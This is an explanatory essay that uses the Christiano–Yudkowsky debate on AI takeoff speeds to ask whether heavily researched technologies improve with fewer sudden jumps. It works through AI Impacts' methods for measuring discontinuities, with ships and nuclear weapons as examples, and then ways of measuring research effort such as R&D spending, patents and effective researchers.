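# Do heavily researched technologies improve with fewer sudden jumps?

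## The claim that heavy research makes progress smoother

Technological progress is sometimes gradual and sometimes abrupt. One proposed explanation is research effort, meaning the people and money devoted to improving a technology. On this view, a technology that many people have worked on for a long time improves in small steps. Sudden advances come mostly from technologies that few people were trying to improve, or from existing technologies put to a new use. The idea became prominent in a debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will advance smoothly or abruptly, but it is a claim about technology in general, so it can be tested against the history of ships, lamps and bombs.

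*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports that Atlantic passenger liners had been getting faster in small increments for about eighty years by the end of the First World War, with a record average speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1909. Explosives, by contrast, made a sudden jump. An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. On that scale, explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, scored around 4,500.

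Liner speed and explosive power are both metrics, meaning quantities that people use to track a technology. A trend is the path that a metric's record values have followed so far, and one can extend it to predict the next values. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance far above that prediction. Researchers usually state its size as the number of extra years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to reach the same value. If liners had been gaining one mile per hour every four years, a ship ten miles per hour above the expected record would be a 40-year jump. If one reads the old record for explosives as a steady percentage gain, power quadrupled every thousand years, and at that rate the nuclear figure was still about 5,600 years away. A trend can also speed up permanently without a jump, if no single advance stands far above it.

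### Christiano's argument

The debate over AI goes back to 2008, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, much as the Industrial Revolution did, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He forecast that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. (It now doubles about every 25 years.) A gradual transition would leave time to test weaker systems and win government support, whereas an abrupt one would give little warning. Christiano put the chance of an abrupt transition at about one in three.

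Christiano gave his clearest account of how research effort affects progress in a series of written debates with Yudkowsky in autumn 2021. He said that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it and try many different approaches. He argued that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress has been gradual by most measures. Sudden advances can still happen in such a field, but their maximum size shrinks relative to the field as the field grows. He also suspected that some apparent surprises in AI come from secrecy. A private team may put in twenty person-years of work before it announces anything, so progress that was gradual to the team looks sudden to outsiders.

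Two beliefs support this claim. The first is that useful advances usually take a lot of work, which Christiano called a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that larger returns draw more people, which he regarded as a slightly weaker fact about sociology. He took each as a separate reason to doubt sudden leaps, though the argument is much stronger when both hold. For example, an engine might need a thousand separate fixes before it can beat the engines already on sale. Each fix improves it only a little, and if the returns are large, several firms will be making fixes at once. One of them will start selling as soon as its engine is slightly better than the competition, so no firm can safely wait until its engine is twice as good. If a single trick were enough to beat the existing engines, the first person to find it would produce a jump, however many others were looking.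 And if the work is long but nobody expects to profit from it, a large gain can go unclaimed for decades until somebody pursues it.

Heavy research can also smooth progress through averaging. Suppose a field advances through independent improvements that are each worth one unit on average, with a typical spread of one unit. Four improvements a year add up to 4 units, give or take 2, so annual progress varies by 50 percent. Four hundred add up to 400 units, give or take 20, a variation of 5 percent. In general, the relative variation falls with the square root of the number of improvements. But this arithmetic breaks down if improvements differ so much in size that one occasionally outweighs all the others together, and adding researchers does not make such a find smaller. A commenter on the 2021 exchange proposed a model with just two factors, total effort and the natural lumpiness of the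 available discoveries, and added that only evidence can show which dominates in practice.

On Christiano's account, jumps should also occur in features that nobody is optimizing. *Takeoff speeds* addresses an awkward example, the evolution of humans from ape ancestors, in which abilities changed hugely and quickly after a very long period of modest change. He argued that evolution had never been selecting for science or toolmaking as such. He thought human engineering behaves in the same way, and wrote that "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time." Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it finally does so, sales leap from almost nothing to millions of units. Such a leap can happen only at a company that has neglected sales for years.

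The claim allows for some jumps even where people are trying hard. Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on the algorithmic problems people care about, and a smaller share for the problems they care about most. Progress here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts the same.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepted that many industries have smooth curves, but he disputed what they prove. He would have predicted the next three years of progress in computer chips by extending the trend line, like anyone else. But he argued that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries where some performance metric happens to be smooth. World economic output is smooth because it adds together so many different things that a leap in one of them barely shows.

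He also thought that people choose their metrics with hindsight. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. A historian who later finds the right scale can draw a steady line through both years, but nobody living through the second would have called it gradual.

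Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons were inventions that either work or do not. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer of 1903, but those prototypes were not slightly slower airplanes. Physicists assembled the first nuclear reactor on a squash court at the University of Chicago, and an hour before it worked, the same pile was almost a working reactor. The reactor shows most clearly how a small change in design can produce a very large change in results. In a chain reaction each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. With a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after ten thousand generations. With a factor of 1.001, only about 0.2 percent higher, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

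If AI or any other technology has a threshold like that, heavy spending will not necessarily make its progress smoother. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take much work, but he thought Christiano's conclusion also required that several parties make large investments before the decisive one, and that those earlier investments already bring large benefits because no sharp threshold lies in the way. He said that it sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people to do something, but that core research teams often do not work well beyond about 50, and that there is not always a predecessor that could do much of the same job.

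Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before it had any practical importance, and he thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it. His view predicts jumps in tiny fields, so this example does not seem to count against it. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Christiano treated them as the outer limit of what is plausible, and pointed out that the country that built them was spending enormous sums on weapons of every kind. When accused of choosing convenient examples, he replied that people had been looking at every case they could find and had found almost nothing that resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI. Grace's collection of historical trends gives this reply some support, because her team chose many of the trends in a search for jumps, so the collection should exaggerate how common jumps are. This does not show that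 jumps are rarer in well-funded fields, which is the part of Christiano's view at issue here.

### Can other technologies tell us anything?

This reflects a disagreement about whether the history of one technology is evidence about another at all. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that how powerful a technology is and how hard it is to build depend on physical facts, not on how many people are looking for it or how much they would value it. Even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by a fact that nobody has discovered yet. He asked what someone in 1800 should have thought on learning that new physics would one day make possible a bomb that could destroy a city. The history of boats and buildings would have been almost no help in estimating the bomb's strength, and could not have shown whether building it would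 take a nation or a lone inventor. It took rare materials, many scientists and a large engineering project, but only because of how nuclear physics works. With different physics, one person might have built it in secret, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that a regularity can be good evidence before anyone knows its cause. If new discoveries in a great many fields very rarely have a large and immediate impact, one could conclude that there is probably some shared, unidentified reason and expect it to keep operating, rather than that the fields have nothing in common and the pattern will not carry over to the next one. Shah compared this to hearing a claim that a stranger named Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house. With no other information, one should put the chance below 10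 percent, because most people don't own one. The estimate should rise a little if Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if she runs a haunted house every October. Similarly, if one technology in twenty has produced a jump, 5 percent is a sensible starting estimate for the next technology, and the details of the case can then raise or lower it.

Bensinger accepted this as a valid form of argument but doubted it was strong enough to make a sudden advance in AI look absurd. He also thought that even rough reasoning about the physics should have counted for more in the bomb case. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" is the sort of detail that justifies a large revision. By the end, they disagreed less about method than about whether AI involves anything comparable to new physics. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the conversation, addressed research effort more directly. He argued that bridges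 and bombs may obey unrelated laws, but people design both, so past cases can show how often researchers make great leaps of insight.

Shah's argument depends on the regularity being real. He asked readers to assume it for the sake of discussion, but it can be checked against historical data.

### Three claims that history can test

The claim that heavy research makes progress smoother is too imprecise to test as it stands. It combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

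The steady-effort claim is that high, stable research effort goes with fewer jumps. It would be weakened if well-funded fields jumped about as often as poorly funded ones, given records of similar length and detail. Because the claim is about stable effort, a jump after spending has multiplied within a few years would not refute it. Christiano himself said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if investment in AI rose tenfold in a single year. A jump in a field with decades of heavy, level funding would refute the claim, or at least several such jumps would, provided the tester decides beforehand where the field begins and ends. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if investors prefer fields that already improve predictably. A single field whose progress became smoother as its funding grew would be more persuasive than any comparison between a well-funded field and a poorly funded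 one.

The neglect claim is that metrics which few people are trying to improve jump more often. Ship size is a fair example, since size is desirable but seldom the main purpose of building a ship. The amount of cotton that one worker can clean in a day is much closer to the purpose of a cotton gin. The claim would be wrong if metrics close to a technology's main purpose jumped as often as those further from it. This is hard to test cleanly because few people keep careful records of things they do not care about, and a gap in the record can look like a jump. The evidence of low effort also has to come from before the gain, since it would be circular to infer neglect from the jump itself.

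The new-use claim is that jumps are more likely when a technology developed for one purpose enters a task that another technology used to dominate. Christiano's own view partly conflicts with this. He thought that new approaches usually start out worse than the established one but improve faster, so an observer can track the continuous progress of both and see in advance that the new one will overtake the old. In a large field, people start investing in the new approach well before then, but in a small field it may go unnoticed until it has already overtaken the old one. The claim would fail if new technologies typically overtook old ones by a narrow margin. It would gain support if they often arrived far ahead, for instance because they couldn't meet some minimum requirement of the task until they had improved elsewhere.

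Grace's 2020 summary of the largest survey of historical jumps covers 38 trends and describes ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. It leaves for future work the question of whether trends jump less "when more effort is going more directly into maximizing them." It also leaves open how often jumps are caused by a new kind of thing, such as the first telegraph cable, which replaced ships as the fastest way to send messages.

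## How to measure a jump in a technology's progress

Grace identified ten events, each worth more than a century of progress, using a procedure that converts historical records into years. AI Impacts, the group she worked with, used it to compare things as different as bridges and bombs. Anyone can do the arithmetic by hand, but it requires several choices, some of which can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

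### From records to years

Any technology can be measured in many ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. They include the amount one worker can clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton and the number of injuries among workers. A new gin might greatly improve one of these and barely change another. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies and trends that might have jumped, then looked for related metrics with usable data. They excluded metrics very far from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because they expected those to jump often and for uninteresting reasons. This is sensible, but it also excludes the most neglected metrics, which are the ones the neglect claim is about.

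The next step is to collect the record values, the best results anyone had achieved by each date. Old sources are often vague. If a machine's output in 1909 was somewhere between 10 and 12, AI Impacts normally enters 10, which can make the next record look more impressive than it was. If an advance came at some point between 2010 and 2015, AI Impacts dates it to 2015, which makes the advance itself look less sudden. Missing records distort the results more than vague ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 only 10 to 25 years ahead. Most likely, there were other early gins that the researchers do not know about.

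The next step is to calculate the prior rate, which is how fast the metric was improving before the advance. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is either linear, gaining the same amount every year, or exponential, gaining the same percentage every year, unless the data clearly fit another pattern. It calculates the rate from the first and last points of the chosen period rather than fitting a line through all the points. It also reconsiders the trend at each new record, so that it compares each advance only with earlier progress.

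For a linear trend, the size of a jump is:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / yearly gain − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, it is:

jump in years = ln(new value / last value) / growth rate − years elapsed

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is ln(last value / first value) divided by the years between those two records. For slow trends this is almost the same as the yearly percentage gain.

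In AI Impacts' example of the linear case, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, but it took 5, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier trend had instead been exponential, growing by a third of a percent a year, the jump would have been about 81 years.

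The first nuclear weapons are a real example of the exponential case. Before them, the record on the TNT scale had grown by roughly 0.11 percent a year, reaching 1.85 in 1942. Nuclear weapons scored 4,500, about 2,400 times higher. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 7.8, so at the old rate this much progress would have taken about 6,800 years. Rounder inputs give about 5,600 years, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

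Subtracting the elapsed years can hide sudden progress. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the formula gives a jump of zero, even though people at the time might well have considered it a jump.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it equals more. Finally, a researcher judges whether the jump is robust, meaning that the new value lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. If the earlier record is short, sparse or noisy, many continuations are plausible, so a surprising value is weaker evidence of a jump. This judgment is subjective, and only 20 of the survey's 88 jumps of ten years or more were judged robust.

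### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump depends on the measure used. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it with John Scott Russell to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. When it launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. The Australian route never had enough traffic for it, and its first voyage to America took in $120,000 rather than the $700,000 the company had expected. Grace could find little reason for its size except that Brunel thought it was a good idea.

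AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest battleships because it had no long record for ships in general. This seems fair because the largest ship of any kind three years earlier was only slightly bigger than those battleships. The comparison uses an old measure of cargo capacity that shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width. By this measure, the navy's record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. On an exponential trend, that is a jump of 416 years, or 407 if size is measured by weight.

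Other readings of the same record give very different answers. A straight line from 1637 makes the jump almost 1,800 years. An exponential that starts in 1804, when growth had picked up, makes it about 214. But the curve that fits the naval data best is neither of these. It is a hyperbola, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in a nearly straight line, which corresponds to the formula:

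tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. The line reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve a ship of any size at all is due by 1869, so no ship built in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* scores 11 years by capacity and 13 by weight.

The *Great Eastern* would still have astonished a shipbuilder in 1857, whichever curve he believed in. Extended from 1855 to 1858, the exponential gives about 3,900 tons and the hyperbola about 4,200, and the ship was more than five times larger than either. The jump shrinks from centuries to a decade under the hyperbola only because that curve rises without limit shortly after 1858. Actual ships did not follow it. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and none had a larger gross tonnage until 1901.

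Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, avoided the problem by measuring how long the same ship's record stood. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the jump in length at 41 years on this basis. The method needs no curve, but it works only in hindsight, and the result depends on both how advanced the ship was and how much anyone later wanted a bigger one.

Sempere's figures for the fastest journey around the world also depend on the trend one assumes. The switch from ships and trains to aircraft in 1931 was a jump of 11 years if one expects a steady saving in days, and 40.5 years if one expects a steady percentage saving. For the arrival of liners and railways in 1870, the two estimates are 740 and 1,986 years. There is a good reason to prefer percentages here, because a steady saving in days would eventually make the journey time negative.

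### Jumps and changes of pace

The *Great Eastern* was a jump without a lasting change of pace, but progress can also speed up without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, progress in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour per year to 164, according to AI Impacts. No single record was more than ten years ahead of a line through the earlier ones, because the new records followed each other so quickly that each step was small. Both kinds of change happened with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that set an airspeed record in 1956. The record was 19 years ahead of the trend, and progress then sped up from 16 miles per hour per year to 129.

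Jumps and sharp changes in the pace of progress often occur together. In a quick count, Grace found that 15 of 38 trends had changed pace sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She thought this should be checked before anyone relied on it. If it holds up, a jump is also a sign that further fast progress is likely.

When the pace of progress changes, the jumps that follow are hard to measure, because it is unclear when to start expecting the new rate. AI Impacts generally adopts a faster trend only at the third point, so it still compares the second advance of a new era with the old, slow rate. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 meters in about 2650 BC, when the previous record for any structure was 13 meters. Some forty years later the Meidum Pyramid reached about 92 meters. By the formula, this was another jump of over a thousand years.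 Grace did not count this second jump as robust, because after Djoser the trend was no longer clear.

This distinction also means that someone who shares Christiano's view can expect AI to bring an enormous acceleration without a jump. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that world economic output over the past 10,000 years roughly follows a hyperbola. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, but it lies on that curve, so it is continuous in Christiano's usage.

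### Slow trends make jumps look larger

Measuring jumps in years has a more serious problem for anyone studying research effort. The exponential formula can be rewritten as:

jump in years = ln(new value / predicted value) / growth rate

The score is how far the advance exceeded the forecast, divided by how fast the field was already moving. If two advances beat their forecasts by the same factor, the one in the slower field gets a higher score.

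A sudden doubling equals about 139 years of progress at the previous rate if the metric had been growing by 0.5 percent a year, but only two years if it had been doubling every two years. A ten-year jump requires a gain of only 5 percent in the slower metric but a 32-fold increase in the faster one. A hundred-year jump requires a gain of 65 percent in the slower metric and roughly a quadrillion-fold increase in the faster one.

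Real records show the effect clearly. The figures below are calculated from AI Impacts' data, and the "multiple" is the new record divided by the old one.

| Advance | Earlier growth per year | Multiple | Jump in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beauvais Cathedral, height, 1569 | 0.008% | 1.01 | 138 |
| *Great Eastern*, cargo capacity, 1858 | 0.43% | 6 | 416 |
| Argon flash, light intensity, 1943 | 0.38% | 45 | 995 |
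| Nuclear weapons, power by weight, 1945 | 0.11% | 2,432 | 6,802 |
| Pellets sent into space, altitude, 1957 | 20% | 645 | 35 |

Beauvais Cathedral was two meters taller than the tallest freestanding structure of its day, which counts as a large jump because the record had risen by only about a centimeter a year since prehistory. Pellets that went 645 times higher than anything before them count as a moderate jump. The robustness test partly corrects for this mismatch, since Grace accepted the pellets as robust and rejected the cathedral, but it cannot make jumps in a fast trend count as large.

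The argon flash, an explosive-driven light source, raised the record for light intensity 45-fold, equal to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. After 1943 the record grew by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers. A 45-fold gain during that period would have equaled only about six years of progress and would not have counted as a jump.

If more research makes a field improve faster, an advance of a given size will equal fewer years of progress in a heavily researched field. A survey that measures jumps in years will then find fewer of them in such fields, even if their advances are just as uneven as those in other fields. It could appear to confirm the steady-effort claim when it has only found that some fields improve faster than others. The differences in speed are large enough for this. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all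 technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 areas of technology. The estimates ranged from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, to 228.8 percent, for some kinds of network software. A doubling takes about 37 years at the first rate and well under a year at the second.

It is less certain that more research effort makes fields improve faster. Singh and colleagues found that an area's rate of improvement did not depend strongly on how many patents it had, and patent counts tend to track research spending. That weakens the worry somewhat, although a field's total patent count is a crude measure of the effort going into it at any one time. The bias would also arise if money flowed to fields that were already improving quickly.

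### Other ways to measure a step

Another option is to leave out the growth rate and report how many times better the new record is than the forecast. The *Great Eastern* then scores between 5 and 6 on either curve. This is the best measure of how different things are the day after an advance, and it does not give a field a higher score for having been slow. But it is biased toward fast fields. An advance that arrives one year early beats the forecast by half a percent in a slow field and by a factor of two in a field that doubles every year, so some apparently large steps in fast fields are only small errors in timing. The comparison should be with the forecast rather than the last record, because a fast field can far exceed its last record just by staying on trend.

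A similar approach is to treat progress as a series of steps separated by waits, and to study the size of the steps and the length of the waits separately. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) did this for 25 technologies in six markets in *Predicting the path of technological innovation*. They found that as the number of competitors grew, performance improved in smaller steps but after longer waits. Christiano would predict the smaller steps, but the longer waits are harder to reconcile with the idea that a crowded field improves steadily. The number of competitors is also a rough measure of research effort, since one large laboratory can outspend ten small firms.

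Another measure divides the size of the surprise by the usual noise in the trend. On a natural logarithmic scale, a doubling is a step of 0.69. If a field's yearly progress typically strays from its trend by 0.02, an unexpected doubling is about 35 times the normal deviation, and if it typically strays by 0.2, about 3.5 times. (If the record follows a random walk, the normal deviation also grows with the square root of the time since the last record.) This is the right measure for a forecaster who wants to know whether something unusual has happened, but it needs a long record, and many historical trends have only a handful of points. It can also mislead when used to compare well-funded fields with poorly funded ones. If heavy research makes progress smoother by averaging over many small improvements, as in the steady-effort claim, it reduces the noise, and dividing by the noise hides the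 difference between the fields. Such comparisons therefore need to include the noise levels themselves.

The last option is to measure the share of a metric's total progress that came in its largest steps. Between the years 800 and 1945, about 86 percent of the logarithmic progress in explosives came in the step to nuclear weapons. Across all of AI Impacts' trends, large robust jumps made up 16 percent of progress on average. This measure tests Christiano's view most directly, because his guess of 10 percent for algorithms people care about is the same kind of figure. The result depends heavily on how complete the record is. A record with only five points has four steps, so the largest must account for at least a quarter of the progress, however smooth the real history was.

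The result also depends on whether one counts single steps or whole periods. Anderson and Tushman studied decades of progress in cement, glass and minicomputers, and found that most of it came during "eras of ferment," the unsettled periods between a breakthrough and the industry's adoption of a standard design. Progress within those periods may still have come in many small steps rather than a few big ones.

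For testing the effect of research effort, I would not rely on years alone, and neither should a reader of any survey that does.

### Choosing the metric in hindsight

All these measures depend on a metric that somebody chose, usually long after the event. Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight applies here, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, thinks the problem makes the measures nearly useless. Gwern argues that with enough archival work and variables, almost anything can be made to look smooth, even the number of coronavirus cases. An outcome can still be sudden for everyone else if a few specialists watched some figure rise for years without knowing where it would lead. Gwern suggests asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions. For example, progress in large ships may have been continuous for the people building them but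 sudden for Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs.

Gwern was responding to a rough survey of 50 technologies, in which Sempere judged that 12 had probably seen a big jump. Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each a little less bad than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because massive state funding made the whole sequence so fast. Radar also passed Gwern's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. Sempere added that if he had been too ready to see continuity, then 12 out of 50 was a lower bound.

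This is a fair defense of his own count, but it replaces the metric with judgment. It also treats a quick series of small steps as a jump, where AI Impacts might have found only a change of pace. Gwern's objection still applies to surveys that do use numbers, and hindsight can create jumps as easily as it removes them. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per pound, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. A researcher can limit the problem by choosing a metric before plotting the data, and by picking one that people at the time were trying to improve or were paying for. A bomb's weight mattered in 1945, for example, because an airplane had to carry it.

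## How to measure research effort

To compare sudden jumps across technologies, a tester needs to measure both the size of each jump and the research effort that preceded it. Nobody records effort directly, so researchers use substitutes such as money spent, people employed, papers, patents and units produced. Which of two fields counts as more heavily researched can depend on the substitute chosen. Several substitutes also rise after a jump, which makes them poor explanations for it.

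### What the usual measures capture

Spending on research and development (R&D) is the most common measure. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* sets the international rules for counting it. Work qualifies only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Copying a rival's product does not count, and neither do routine changes to a firm's own, so many of the small fixes that make progress gradual may be missing from the figures. Small engineering firms often have no research department and list such work under "design and drawing." The rules also require a plan, a budget and records, so they suit corporate laboratories better than independent inventors such as the Wright brothers.

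The figures also depend on which firms the survey covers. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, explain that the main American survey concentrated on large manufacturers until 1992, when it added small firms and several other industries. Because this wider coverage could look like a surge in research, they reweighted the later samples to resemble the earlier ones.

Counting researchers avoids the problem of changing prices, but the total depends on how they are counted. A university with 100 professors who each spend two days a week on research has 100 researchers by headcount but 40 in full-time equivalents. Both methods give a beginner the same weight as a leading researcher, and neither includes spending on laboratory equipment.

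Paper counts can show interest in a field years before it has any products. But they miss the many results that firms keep secret, and they measure research output rather than effort. If a discovery makes follow-up studies easy, the number of papers can rise sharply while the number of researchers barely changes.

Historians like patents because the records go back so far. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), the economist Zvi Griliches warned that they can look like "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity." He pointed out that most patents cover minor improvements and a few are extremely valuable, but researchers rarely know which are which. It is also hard to assign a patent to a field. American statistics once showed Japanese aircraft patents growing fast, although Japan's aircraft industry was rudimentary. The statisticians had counted every engine patent under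 both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese ones were for car engines.

The amount of work behind a patent varies too. Until the mid-1970s France granted more than 90 percent of applications, and Germany about 35 percent. Griliches traced a fall in American grants during the 1970s to budget cuts at the Patent Office rather than to a slowdown in invention.

Finally, some researchers use cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. It reflects what people learn by making things, which R&D figures mostly miss. But it cannot measure work on a technology that nobody has produced yet, and it is hard to separate from the passage of time. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative production eventually does too. A cost that falls steadily for any reason will then appear to fall because of production.

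### Counting effective researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, combined spending and people in a single measure:

effective researchers = R&D spending / average wage of highly educated workers

Research effort can be measured in effective researchers, calculated by dividing annual research spending by the average graduate's wage. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when the average graduate earns $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If both figures double over the next twenty years, it still has 200. Spending on equipment counts as the number of people the same money could have hired. A researcher on half the average wage counts as half a person, because a growing field may have to hire less talented people. This wage adjustment works only if pay reflects ability, which is more plausible in industry than in universities.

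The economists then divided a technology's rate of improvement by its number of effective researchers to get "research productivity." Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. They collected R&D spending data for 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that effective research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate stayed roughly constant, so each effective researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971.

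The result depends heavily on which spending counts as semiconductor research. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions in their 2017 working paper. One weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, and gave an eightfold rise. A broader definition counted all R&D by specialist chip firms and gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold rise, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. That figure mostly reflects the growth of a young company and is a poor measure of how crowded the field was.

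The blog Nintil reworked the data using only TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment. Their combined spending rose about 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015, while American graduate wages rose 1.9-fold, so effort grew about eightfold. Nintil reports almost the same result after adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages, but its figure of 55.5 percent inflation over the period implies a tenfold rise. Either figure implies faster annual growth than the 18-fold estimate, which covers 43 years.

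Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as much useful work, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this by raising effort to a power below one. With a power of three-quarters, twice as many researchers do only 1.7 times as much useful work, and the 18-fold rise in semiconductor research shrinks to about ninefold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is probably worse when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. If so, spending figures overstate how much useful effort a surge adds.

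The economists assumed that chips improved by a constant 35 percent a year. This is reasonable for studying long-run productivity, but it removes any jumps before the calculation starts, so the case is not evidence that heavy research makes progress smooth. Effort on chips rose many times over without making them improve faster, so the bias from measuring jumps in years should be small when comparing early chips with later ones. It could still be large when comparing chips with ships.

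### Later criticism

Most recent criticism concerns the output of research rather than the amount. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked American firms to their patents from 1977 to 2021. They too found that research spending rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of R&D rose, as did the number of especially influential patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 4.8 percent more. They concluded that firms were still finding ideas, but that other factors were holding back growth.

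Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* uses an example from farming to explain the difference between developing improvements and adopting them. Researchers might develop better seeds every year, but if farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the researchers look unproductive. Delayed adoption can also cause a jump in a metric based on what people use, because they may adopt several years of improvements at once, even if the research was gradual.

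Ando and colleagues also dispute the idea that research has become less effective. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of R&D in American manufacturing has roughly doubled since the 1970s. They think a firm's discoveries now make its rivals' products obsolete sooner, so firms must keep spending on R&D to maintain their position.

Neither study overturns the finding that research effort has grown enormously, but Fort and colleagues show a weakness in how economists usually measure it. Firms in the official R&D surveys accounted for 65 percent of patents at the start of the study period and 59 percent at the end, so the surveys missed a growing share of invention. To fill the gap, Fort and colleagues also measured payroll at laboratories and other places where firms do technical work. They found that patents per R&D dollar rose across all firms but fell among publicly traded ones,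 so the same rise in patenting can imply different amounts of extra effort depending on the sample.

### Four meanings of "heavily researched"

Even with perfect data, "heavily researched" could mean that a field has many researchers now, a large stock of accumulated research, a recent surge of new researchers, or a lot of effort aimed directly at improving the metric being studied.

The stock needs a formula, because old research loses value. Ando and colleagues use the standard one:

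next year's stock = this year's research + (1 − obsolescence rate) × this year's stock

If a field does the same amount of research every year, its research stock settles at the yearly amount divided by the annual obsolescence rate. With 10 percent obsolescence per year, 500 researchers eventually maintain a stock of 5,000 researcher-years.

Directness depends on what the researchers are trying to improve. In their work on crops, Bloom and colleagues counted research on breeding and protecting plants, but excluded research on farm machinery and on handling crops after harvest because it wasn't aimed at yield per acre.

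The table below compares three technologies using invented numbers. The number of researchers has stayed constant for decades in turbines and lamps, but rose from 100 to 1,200 three years ago in batteries. The stocks are calculated with 10 percent obsolescence, and the last column includes only researchers trying to reduce weight.

| Technology | Researchers now | Stock in researcher-years | Growth over three years | Researchers working on weight |
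|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Batteries | 1,200 | 3,981 | 12-fold | 300 |
| Turbines | 1,000 | 10,000 | none | 50 |
| Lamps | 500 | 5,000 | none | 400 |

Batteries rank first by current level and by growth, but last by stock. Turbines have by far the largest stock, yet hardly anyone is trying to make them lighter. Lamps have the fewest researchers overall but the most working on weight. The ranking by stock also depends on the obsolescence rate. At 30 percent, the highest rate Ando and colleagues tried, batteries overtake lamps, with about 2,700 researcher-years against 1,700.

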